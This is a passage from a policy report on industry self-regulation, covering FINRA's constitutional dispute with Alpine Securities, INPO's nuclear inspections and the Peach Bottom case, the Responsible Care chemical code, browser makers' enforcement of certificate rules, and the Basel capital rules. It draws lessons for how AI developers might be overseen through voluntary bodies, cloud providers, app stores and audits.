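Alpine Securities, a brokerage, has fought FINRA's authority in court since 2022. In March of that year, a FINRA hearing panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and securities and charged them unreasonable fees. The panel ordered Alpine's expulsion and issued an immediate cease-and-desist order. Alpine's appeal within FINRA suspended the expulsion. FINRA's enforcement staff later alleged that Alpine had violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times, and they began a faster proceeding to expel it.

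Alpine argues that under the Constitution, if FINRA is part of the government, the president should control its leaders, and if it is private, Congress cannot give it the power to close another private company.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court partly agreed with the second point. Congress may give a private body a share of government power only if a government agency keeps the final say. The SEC could review an expulsion, but FINRA could expel a firm first, and the firm might be ruined before the SEC ruled. The court therefore held that FINRA probably could not lawfully expel a firm before that review. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) sets out this reasoning. One of the three judges, Justin Walker, would have gone further. He also objected to FINRA investigating, prosecuting and initially judging firms that the law forces to join it.

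The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in 2025. FINRA then changed its rules so that an expulsion takes effect only after the SEC completes its review or the firm lets the deadline to request one pass (SEC notice, 2025). The SEC has since cited the Alpine decision in suspending the expulsion of another member, a crowdfunding site, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Stays FINRA Expulsions of Crowdfunding Portal Member*.

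FINRA argues that the SEC controls its rules and can overturn its decisions, so FINRA does not exercise government power alone. It also argues that the SEC lacks the staff to police thousands of brokers itself. In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell accepted that FINRA is private and subordinate to the SEC, and dismissed Alpine's suit. Alpine said it would appeal.

Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers in similar cases, calls the SEC's review "symbolic at best". He argues that the SEC relies on evidence from FINRA's own proceedings, where a firm has fewer ways to defend itself than in court. The SEC decides such appeals afresh, but that helps a firm less if its best evidence never entered the record.

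Other challenges are under way. In one, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market law firm, filed a brief in July 2026 arguing that the Constitution "forbids privatizing the presidency".

### Which features a voluntary body would lack

Brokers comply with FINRA's rules mainly because they must join and FINRA can start the process of removing them. That power has little effect unless someone also looks for breaches. NASD membership was compulsory both in early 1994, when dealers were reporting trades late, and in 1995, when fewer did. The threat of removal also doesn't work on everyone. If FINRA's allegations are right, Alpine kept overcharging customers after a panel had ordered its expulsion, when it may have felt it had little left to lose.

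The convention on eighths shows that an industry can enforce a rule without a statute, but the conditions were unusually favourable because dealers profited from the rule and could see on their screens when someone broke it. A rule that makes AI developers delay a release for testing would cost them money, and competitors could not tell from a screen whether the tests had been thorough.

Government approval of rules was a poor guard against capture. The SEC had supervised the NASD for more than fifty years when the scandal broke. Dealers never submitted their convention for approval, and the NASD could favour market makers by failing to enforce good rules, without changing them. Two economists were able to expose the problem because Nasdaq's price quotations were available to study. The SEC could then compel dealers to hand over their recordings, and it had the authority to punish the NASD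 and make it reform.

The contribution of the board's public majority is harder to judge, because it arrived together with new staff, procedures and trading rules, and some spreads had narrowed sharply two years earlier. Outside board members can ask why a memorandum like the one from 1992 went unanswered, but only if they see it.

A voluntary body, such as the one Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, could copy several of these features. It could give outsiders most of its board seats, reserve others for small companies, keep its inspectors independent and publish its data. But it could not make competitors join or force an unwilling company to produce evidence, and no agency above it would hear a competitor's appeal or order reforms if its founders neglected the rules. Thomas also notes that the statute lets FINRA coordinate standards among rival firms without breaking antitrust law,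 while competitors who agree on rules by themselves have no such protection.

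## Safety codes of the nuclear and chemical industries

American brokers must join FINRA by law, but no law makes an electricity company join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) or a chemical manufacturer adopt its industry's code, Responsible Care. Leading companies created each after a disaster at one firm damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO, which once helped force out a utility's top executives. Most chemical manufacturers stayed out of Responsible Care, and those that joined seem to have cut their pollution no faster than the rest.

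### A reputation in common

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and told the industry to set and police its own as well. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December.

INPO's founding chairman said of the aftermath of the Three Mile Island accident that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, echoes the remark. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) compares an industry's reputation to a fishery that all its members share and any of them can ruin. It cites research showing that electric utility shares fell as a group after Three Mile Island, though the accident happened at only one company.

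A shared reputation gives every company a reason to want its competitors to be safe, but much less reason to pay for its own safety. Suppose an industry has 100 companies of equal size, and each company that spends $3 million on safety saves the industry $10 million in lost business, spread evenly. If they all spend, each pays $3 million and saves $10 million. But a company's own $3 million saves it only $100,000, so it does best by *free-riding*, or spending nothing while the others pay. With 26 companies, roughly the number of nuclear utilities, the saving rises to about $385,000, still far less than $3 million. A small industry therefore needs some way to make its members pay, just as a large one does.

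### Inspections, grades and insurance

In 2010 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. About a third of a typical team of 20 were permanent inspectors. Another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined only for that visit.

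The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, watching the staff work and testing operators in a simulator. It took another week or two to write and review its findings. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to focus on ticking boxes. It also matched the industry's salaries, so it had less trouble than a government agency in hiring people who understood reactors.

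INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO announced only the sites with a 1, which one former executive compared to an Academy Award. Michael Morris, who chaired a utility with a nuclear plant in Michigan, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

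The grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company owned by the industry, insured plants against damage and interruptions and charged less for sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and might well have lost its cover. Although membership was formally voluntary, no utility had ever tried to leave.

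### Peach Bottom

The best-documented case of INPO's pressure on a member concerns the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the Philadelphia Electric Company operated and co-owned. The company's president, Austin (1988), sent the federal regulator a letter in January 1988 in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, had set out the whole history of the case for the company's board.

INPO found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant a 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were defensive, but they drew up improvement plans, and the plant received a better grade, a 4, in late 1986. Around then the company also hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control-room crews more professional. The crews resented them. The engineers told management how the operators were behaving,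 and when nothing changed, they told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors shut after its investigators confirmed that operators sometimes slept on duty or left the control area unattended (Stello 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). Philadelphia Electric's own interviews later revealed that everyone in the control room had been asleep on one occasion, and that staff had played video games and had rubber-band fights.

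The oil spill commission says INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. Pate's chronology suggests that the engineers did, and its first mention of sleeping operators is dated March 1987, more than two years after INPO's first warning. The commission also says that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. That may have become true later, but Peach Bottom ran for fifteen months after receiving its first 5.

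INPO had much more effect once the plant was closed and the company needed permission to restart it. A panel from other utilities objected that the company was blaming the operators and sparing its own executives. In September 1987 the NRC publicly rejected the same excuse. A spokesman called the chairman's rebuke "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO inspected the plant again that month and again rated it 5. At an October meeting the chief executive asked the inspectors, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised.

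In his letter of January 1988, Pate called the affair "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the heads of the NRC, and he wanted every board member to have one. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group, and other top executives also lost their jobs.

The episode established INPO's reputation within the industry, but three years of private criticism had not changed the company. Its executives lost their positions after a regulator closed the plant and INPO took its complaints to people with power over them.

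### Safer reactors and secret reports

By the industry's own figures, American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. INPO's president told the oil spill commission that a typical reactor used to shut down automatically about seven times a year, and that by 2010 the average reactor had none. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* adds that output rose from about 63 percent of the maximum in the 1980s to about 91 percent, while workers' routine radiation exposure fell by a factor of six.

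INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. The NRC was also setting and enforcing rules throughout these years. Utilities had a commercial reason to improve too: an INPO executive quoted in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) says that even a simple emergency shutdown now costs about $10 million. Because every utility joined INPO, there are no non-members to compare them with. A 1998 MIT study cited by Camacho modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns, but such a model depends on its assumptions about how the industry would have performed without INPO.

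Outsiders also cannot check the grades, and people who live near a reactor never learn its grade. INPO shows the grades to the utilities' chief executives and site managers, lets the insurer see them, and tells the NRC about serious problems. It shares useful lessons with other plants without naming the site.

The argument for secrecy is that managers will admit faults to their peers that they would hide from a newspaper. Claims Journal listed this private criticism among the reasons INPO worked. The argument against secrecy is that outsiders cannot tell whether INPO grades its members too leniently. In 2010, 80 to 90 percent of the grades were a 1 or a 2, which could mean that the plants were excellent or that the graders were lenient.

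Peach Bottom gives some support to each side. Pate marked his letter "private and confidential", and a public report would probably have been less blunt. But INPO's criticism had little effect while it stayed between the inspectors and the executives they criticised. The letter is public today because the NRC released it after a freedom-of-information request.

### What Responsible Care asked of its members

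In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care the following year. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's trade association now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in October 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent over the 1980s.

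The association made the programme a condition of membership. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that the codes required certain practices but set no pollution targets. The code on pollution required "ongoing reduction" of waste, which a company could arguably achieve by using less office paper. Members chose their own targets, as AI developers later did with their thresholds.

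Each company also assessed its own compliance in a yearly report that its chief executive signed. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by 2000. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

A company that disliked the codes could stay out. Nash notes that firms get many of the benefits of a trade association, such as its lobbying, without joining. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes two problems besides this free-riding. Poor performers may join to look like good ones, which economists call adverse selection, and members may make less effort once they have joined, a form of moral hazard.

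### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox tested the programme using data from 3,606 plants that belonged to about 1,500 companies. The data covered the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. The programme's members, 130 companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996, owned about a third of the plants. The other companies were the comparison group.

Some chemicals can do far more harm per pound than others, so King and Lenox weighted each by the smallest spill that companies had to report to the authorities. That threshold was one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the most toxic chemicals counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and measured how far each plant was above or below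 that level.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990 non-members improved faster than they had before, while members continued at about the same rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a report on members alone could have made the programme look like a success.

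The finding is uncertain because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully in the first place. It is safer to conclude only that there is no sign the programme helped.

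Selection usually makes a voluntary code look more effective than it is, because careful companies are the most likely to join. In this case, however, the companies that joined were dirtier, on average, than others in their branches of the industry. If dirty plants are harder to clean up, the code might look less effective than it was.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this distortion by using factors that would make a company more likely to join but would not directly change pollution at the plant they were studying. In their example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow has then already paid part of the cost of Responsible Care and is more likely to join, but the pressure should not by itself change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner or dirtier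 when such pressure makes their owners more likely to join, the programme is the probable cause. Another factor they used was whether a company belonged to the trade association before the programme existed.

The method fails if pressure on one plant affects another. Dow might use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana, which would make the programme look better than it was. Or it might move its dirtiest work from New Jersey to Louisiana, which would make the programme look worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no sign of such a problem in their statistical checks, though such checks cannot rule it out.

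In an early version of the study, with 2,735 plants, the average effect on pollution per employee was too small to distinguish from zero. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase would cancel nearly four years of progress. The change between versions is a reason to doubt the exact figure, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average. King and Lenox didn't find a reduction either.

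### Fewer accidents, and little from the auditors

The same two economists found a large benefit when they studied accidents instead of pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 percent. The study counts only accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*). A second method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a benefit less than a quarter as large, though still worth about $180 million a year in avoided losses.

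Responsible Care may have worked better on accidents than on toxic releases because companies have more reason of their own to prevent accidents. An explosion destroys equipment, injures staff and makes the news. Releasing somewhat more of a toxic chemical than necessary may save a plant money, and few people will notice even though the figures are public.

In 2002 the chemical industry responded to criticism from King and Lenox by saying that it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member had to be certified by an outside auditor.

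Third-party certification should have made a difference if the main weakness of Responsible Care was that companies assessed themselves. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other companies across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants and found no discernible effect on accidents. One possible reason is that an auditor can confirm that a company has a system for managing pollution without asking it to pollute less.

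*Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), published by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members, which could have made larger cuts.

### Why INPO had more power over its members

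Both industries had a bad reputation to repair, which explains why companies wrote the codes but not why the two industries differed. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after a major crisis in the industry, and less once Responsible Care existed. The programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation even though it did not make members cleaner. A trade association can try to change what people think of pollution instead of reducing it, as King and Lenox observe, whereas a fishermen's union cannot make up for a lack of fish by changing public opinion.

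The small number of nuclear companies made peer pressure easier. Their twenty-six chief executives could meet in one room, their plants had similar problems, and regulation limited competition between them. Chemical companies make products as different as industrial gases and synthetic fibres, and most were not in the association. But peer pressure was also weak at first in the nuclear industry. Philadelphia Electric's executives knew what their colleagues thought of the Peach Bottom plant, but carried on as before for years.

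Inspection helps only if someone acts on the lapses it finds. INPO's inspectors saw more of a plant than any chemical auditor is likely to, but they could not make Philadelphia Electric change by reporting what they found. Certification gave outsiders a closer look at chemical companies, with no measurable result. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written for the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King lists impartial checking as one mark of effective programmes, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members.

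The clearest contrast between the two cases is the threat of closure by a regulator. INPO could raise a utility's insurance costs, and it was backed by the NRC, which could close a reactor. The Chemical Manufacturers Association could only expel a company, and antitrust law limited what else it could do to members. The Environmental Protection Agency also regulated chemical plants, but it did not enforce the parts of Responsible Care that went beyond the law. Two industries are too few to show how much each difference mattered, but the order of events at Peach Bottom suggests that INPO depended heavily on the NRC.

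The NRC now plans fewer inspections. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified the plan partly by pointing to the industry's own safety culture, and he calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The two bodies work closely together, and jointly prepared the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which describes nuclear safety for other governments to review. INPO may well be the more thorough inspector, but if the NRC becomes less willing to close a plant, INPO's warnings will carry less weight with a company that wants to ignore them.

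INPO also has to deal with companies that had no part in writing its rules. In April 2026, Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said that applying INPO's model to smaller reactors raised questions and that it was too early to commit fully. The company first wanted to know how the NRC would oversee small reactors, the adviser said. INPO accepts that it developed around large conventional plants, and it has invited newcomers onto a committee that can influence how it works. That may answer their complaint about the rules, but they still lack the old utilities' reason to join, since most have never run a reactor and have less to lose from an accident at someone else's.

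## Browser makers and the rules for website certificates

Nuclear plants took INPO's warnings seriously because a regulator could close them. Browser makers enforce their security rules without a regulator because they can put a certificate issuer out of business themselves. They have forced two large issuers, Symantec and Entrust, out of the market. In 2020 Apple also imposed a rule that most issuers had voted down five months earlier.

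### What a certificate does

A customer who opens a bank's website on a café's wireless network cannot see whether the computer answering belongs to the bank or to someone at the next table who wants the customer's password. A *website certificate* is a digital file that ties the bank's web address to a cryptographic key that only the bank holds. The bank gets the file from an *issuer*, also called a certificate authority, which is supposed to check that the applicant controls the address before signing it. The customer's browser checks the signature before it loads the page.

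Each browser relies on a list of trusted certificate issuers. If a website's certificate comes from an issuer that is not on the list, the browser shows a full-page warning instead of the website. Few websites would pay for a certificate that drives visitors away, so an issuer removed from a major browser's list can sell almost no certificates.

Browser makers have good reason to be strict about their list of trusted issuers, because any issuer on it can sign a certificate for any website. A bank that chooses a careful issuer is still at risk if another issuer on the list is careless.

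### A forum with two kinds of vote

Certificate issuers and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. Its main rulebook since 2011 has been the Baseline Requirements. A change needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and a majority of those cast by browser makers. The millions of organisations that run websites have no vote unless they are also issuers, as Amazon and Visa are.

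The Forum cannot punish issuers that break its rules. Browser makers enforce the rules by making compliance a condition of staying on their lists of trusted issuers, and they can add conditions of their own. If issuers vote down a proposal in the Forum, a browser maker can therefore still require them to follow it.

### The fight over certificate lifetimes

Every certificate has an expiry date. Browser makers spent years trying to cut the maximum lifetime to about 13 months. The limit was roughly three years at the time of the first ballot and 825 days at the time of the second.

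| Date | Proposal | Issuers | Browser makers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | About 13 months | Only Let's Encrypt in favour | 2 for, 2 against, 1 abstained | Failed |
| September 2019 | About 13 months | 11 for, 20 against, 2 abstained | 7 for, 0 against | Failed |
| February 2020 | 398 days, from 1 September 2020 | No vote | Apple acted alone | Imposed |
| April 2025 | Steps down to 47 days by March 2029 | 25 for, 0 against, 5 abstained | 4 for, 0 against | Passed |

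The 2017 figures come from Helme, in *Ballot SC22*, and the Forum published the other counts.

Google's Ryan Sleevi proposed the 2019 limit, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) sets out his case. An issuer could reuse its check of a website for up to 825 days and then issue a certificate valid for another 825, so a mistake could last for four and a half years. Someone could also obtain an 825-day certificate, sell the web address a month later, and still hold a valid certificate for the buyer's website for more than two years. A 47-day certificate would remain valid for about 17 days after the sale. Issuers can revoke a certificate early, but browsers do not reliably detect the revocation.

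Entrust, an American issuer, voted no. Writing for Entrust in *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) said the sponsors had described hypothetical problems without a comprehensive security analysis. He also cited a survey by DigiCert, another issuer, in which 81 percent of the customers who responded opposed the change and 70 percent had no automatic way to replace certificates. Josefowitz (2019), of the browser maker Opera, supported the change but conceded that it would be "vastly unpopular" with website operators.

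The ballot won only 35 percent of the issuers' votes. The following February, Apple announced at a Forum meeting that it would enforce a 398-day limit anyway, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020* (2020). Google's representative there supported the move.

Apple's browser, Safari, had about 18 percent of the market, but the security researcher Scott Helme thought this was enough to enforce its new limit. A website cannot give up nearly a fifth of its visitors, and it normally uses one certificate for all of them. Issuers could not sell a two-year certificate that failed on every iPhone. About a quarter of the leading websites in Helme's data had certificates over the limit and would need shorter ones at their next renewal.

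Apple also threatened the issuers directly. DigiCert's Dean Coclin (2020) explained in *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F* that Apple would treat each overlong certificate as a violation that could get the issuer removed from the list. An issuer therefore could not keep selling two-year certificates, even to customers who did not care about Safari. Coclin had at first assumed that overlong certificates would just not work on Apple's devices, but other Forum members corrected him. In *One Year Public Trust SSL Certificates*, Coclin (2020) complained that Apple had acted "unilaterally". Infosecurity Magazine's *TLS Certificates Now Have 398 Day Lifespans* reported that by September 398 days was the limit for all publicly trusted certificates.

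Five years later, Apple proposed a much shorter limit of 47 days, and no issuer voted against it. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) shows that six of the twenty issuers that had opposed the 2019 limit, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, voted for the 47-day limit. Three abstained, and the other eleven do not appear in the count under the same names.

The former opponents may have changed their minds about the security case, but they had other reasons to vote yes. The 2025 plan gave websites four years to adapt. It also threatened issuers' income less than it might seem, because many sell subscriptions and replace certificates as often as necessary. And voting no would have achieved little, since Apple had already shown that it could act without a vote. It is therefore unclear from the vote whether the former opponents were persuaded or just resigned to the plan, which is the difficulty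 Hurd describes with inferring motives from public behaviour.

The change took effect on 16 May 2025, according to *Results of Review Period* (Zacharopoulos, 2025). Its first step, a limit of 200 days, applied from 15 March 2026. Two issuers say they acted before that deadline, though they may not represent the industry. DigiCert cut its certificates to 199 days on 24 February, and SSL.com moved to 198 days on 11 March, according to an update to its article *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*. The limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 in March 2029.

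Issuers have not rebelled since. In July 2026 a follow-up ballot on validity periods passed by 19 votes to 0 among issuers and 2 to 0 among browser makers, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026). Four more of the issuers that had voted no in 2019 supported it.

### Removing Symantec and Entrust

Symantec was too large for browser makers to reject all its certificates at once. According to figures from Sleevi quoted in *Symantec vs. Google* (Ullrich, 2017), in January 2015 the company had issued more than 30 percent of all valid certificates, and its certificates accounted for 42 percent of Firefox users' certificate checks.

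That year Google discovered that Symantec had issued certificates for web addresses it did not own, including some of Google's. Google made Symantec record all its new certificates in public logs from June 2016. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs a certificate company, searched the logs and found more than 100 other certificates that Symantec should not have issued. Google investigated and concluded in March that Symantec had not properly validated at least 30,000 certificates.

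Symantec called this "exaggerated and misleading", according to TechTarget's *Google considers options on Symantec certificate authority 'failures'*. It said the true number was 127, that no consumer had suffered harm and that Google was singling it out. The two companies seem to have counted different things. Symantec counted certificates identified as faulty, while Google objected that Symantec had let outside organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, so nobody could rely on those organisations' checks.

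After months of public debate, Google settled on a plan that gave websites more time than its first proposal but went further by ending Chrome's trust in all certificates from Symantec's old systems by October 2018. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert instead of rebuilding it, according to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Chrome then removed trust in stages, as Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* records.

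Entrust lost browser makers' trust for less dramatic failures. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), published in June, Google cited six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, asked Entrust for a plan to regain its trust. In *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, Wilson (2024) found that the plan's commitments differed little from those Entrust had made in 2020 and then broken. Firefox would reject certificates issued after 30 November.

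In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's chief executive expressed disappointment but admitted that the company had misread the Forum's rules and issued faulty certificates (Wilkinson, 2024). He described some of the errors as unrelated to security. The rules required Entrust to revoke such certificates within five days, but it had given customers extra time. In January 2025, Entrust announced the sale of its public certificate business to Sectigo, a competitor (Entrust, 2025).

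There is little sign that the browser makers were punishing Entrust for opposing the shorter lifetimes in 2019. GoDaddy and GlobalSign had also voted no and stayed on the lists, and Entrust admitted the violations. Its offence was to side with customers who wanted more time, a natural temptation for an issuer because its customers pay it.

### Did certificates get better?

Certificates are public, so outsiders can measure compliance without asking the issuers. In *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2018) turned the Forum's rules and a related internet standard into 220 automated checks. They ran the checks on 240 million certificates that browsers trusted, and applied each rule only to certificates issued after it took effect.

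The share of new certificates containing an error fell from 12.4 percent in 2012 to 0.02 percent in 2017. Much of this improvement came from the growth of a few careful issuers. Let's Encrypt, Comodo and cPanel had signed 80 percent of the certificates in use in July 2017, and only 13 of Let's Encrypt's 37 million contained an error. But the number of faulty certificates also fell, from about 287,000 a year to 23,000, while the total issued rose from 2.3 million to 102 million. If the number of faulty certificates had stayed the same, the error rate would have fallen only to about 0.28 percent.

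Many issuers did worse than the averages suggest. Nearly half of the issuing organisations, most of them small, made errors in at least a tenth of their certificates. Among issuers of more than 100,000 certificates, those with higher error rates were more likely to lose browsers' trust. Small issuers with high error rates attracted little discussion, so the threat of removal probably deterred them less.

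The threat of removal may have helped to reduce errors, but the timing does not prove it. The error rate had already fallen to 0.5 percent by 2015, before browser makers removed Symantec and the other issuers that Kumar and colleagues name. The checks also cover only what a certificate contains, not whether the issuer verified who controlled the website, which was Google's main complaint about Symantec. Symantec's error rate was 0.8 percent, lower than GoDaddy's 2.4 percent, but browser makers did not remove GoDaddy.

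Public measurement also let issuers defend themselves. A correction to *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* explains that software bugs had wrongly given seven organisations high error rates. Two issuers, D-TRUST and Microsec, had pointed out the mistakes.

### Whether browser makers should have this power

Issuers had not agreed to Apple's limit, but they complied because they needed Apple's software to accept their certificates. Apple is a private company, and no public authority had approved its rule.

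Much of the burden fell on website operators, who had no vote. A hospital with 200 certificates, each taking a technician half an hour to replace by hand, would spend about 90 hours a year on the work under a 398-day limit and almost 780 under a 47-day limit. The shorter limit would therefore force it to buy or build an automatic system. The sponsors of the 2025 ballot reply that websites should have one already. The rules have always required issuers to revoke certificates within 24 hours in some emergencies, and a hospital that needs weeks to replace them would have websites without valid certificates in the meantime.

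The objection to unaccountable power is harder to answer. Unlike a broker that FINRA expels, Entrust had no agency to appeal to when Google and Mozilla dropped it. Both companies published their reasons, and Mozilla took outside comments before deciding, but each company still decided for itself whether Entrust had broken its rules. The Forum's two-thirds requirement also did little to protect issuers, as Apple's case shows. Issuers could block changes to the common rules, but Apple broke no Forum rule by setting a stricter standard for the certificates it would accept.

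The best argument for the browser makers is that they act for people who have no seat in the Forum. The café customer did not choose the bank's issuer and cannot inspect its work. Issuers answer to the website owners who pay them, and most of those owners wanted less trouble. Shorter lifetimes reduce how long a bad certificate can do harm, though Bailey was right in 2019 that nobody had weighed the total benefit against the total cost. Apple had less to gain commercially than the market makers who ran the NASD's committees, since it does not sell website certificates. Google runs an issuer, so its motives are easier to question.

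### What could act as the browser for AI

Most AI developers rent the computers that run their models, so a cloud provider could refuse to run a model it considers unsafe. But it would have less power over developers than a browser maker has over websites, because a model needs only one cloud and a website has to work in every major browser. If a provider with 18 percent of the cloud market refused to run any model that had not passed a biological-weapons test, Pellam could move its untested model to another provider and keep its customers. The main providers would have to act together, and competitors who agree to shut a company out may break antitrust law. Some of them, including Google, also compete with Pellam.

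App stores resemble browsers more closely. A consumer app usually needs to be on both iPhones and Android phones, so either Apple or Google could impose a test on its own. But Pellam could still offer its model through a website or sell it to businesses that connect to it from their own software. A large buyer, such as a government, can withhold only its own contract, but that may be enough if the contract is worth more than the cost of testing.

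Any of these gatekeepers would also need evidence it could check. A browser can enforce a limit on certificate lifetimes by reading two dates. A cloud provider could confirm just as quickly that an auditor had signed Pellam's test report, but not whether the auditor had spent four weeks on it or an afternoon. Google had the same problem with Symantec, whose certificates could look correct even when nobody had properly checked the applicant. Google discovered this through public logs and then stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. A cloud provider could likewise refuse reports from careless auditors if auditors had to publish enough about their work for outsiders to catch them.

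Most of these controls don't work on open-weight models. A download site could refuse to host an untested model, and a cloud provider could refuse to run one that needs more hardware than most people own, but neither could do much about copies already on other people's machines. Google can withdraw its trust in a certificate later because Chrome checks it each time someone visits the website, whereas people can run a downloaded model without any such check.

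## Bank capital rules written by a club of rich countries

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes international rules on how much of their own money banks must put at risk, but it has no power to exclude a bank or a country, as a browser maker can exclude an issuer from its trusted list. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set it up at the end of 1974, after the collapse of the German bank Herstatt had disrupted currency markets. The Committee is not based on a treaty, and it acknowledges in its charter that its decisions "do not have legal force". They bind banks only once national authorities turn them into domestic rules.

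The Basel Committee had members from only twelve countries when it issued its capital rule in 1988, but more than 100 countries adopted the rule. Some of those twelve have since been slower than many latecomers to follow the Committee's newer rules.

### The 8 percent rule

A bank's *capital* is mostly its shareholders' money, and it absorbs the first losses. If a bank lends 100 million, 92 million of it from depositors, borrowers can default on 8 million before the depositors lose anything. Shareholders often prefer to put in less, because the same profit then gives them a higher return on their money. A country that demands more capital than its neighbours may therefore put its own banks at a disadvantage.

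The Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s made the Basel Committee's members worry that their largest banks had too little capital. According to the Committee's own history, they also wanted to remove the advantage that lenient rules gave some countries' banks. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a standard between themselves, and the other members had to consider what would happen to their banks in New York and London if they stayed out. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that American politicians wanted an international rule largely to shift costs onto Japanese competitors. Japan won a concession that let banks count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital, which helped Japanese banks because they owned many shares.

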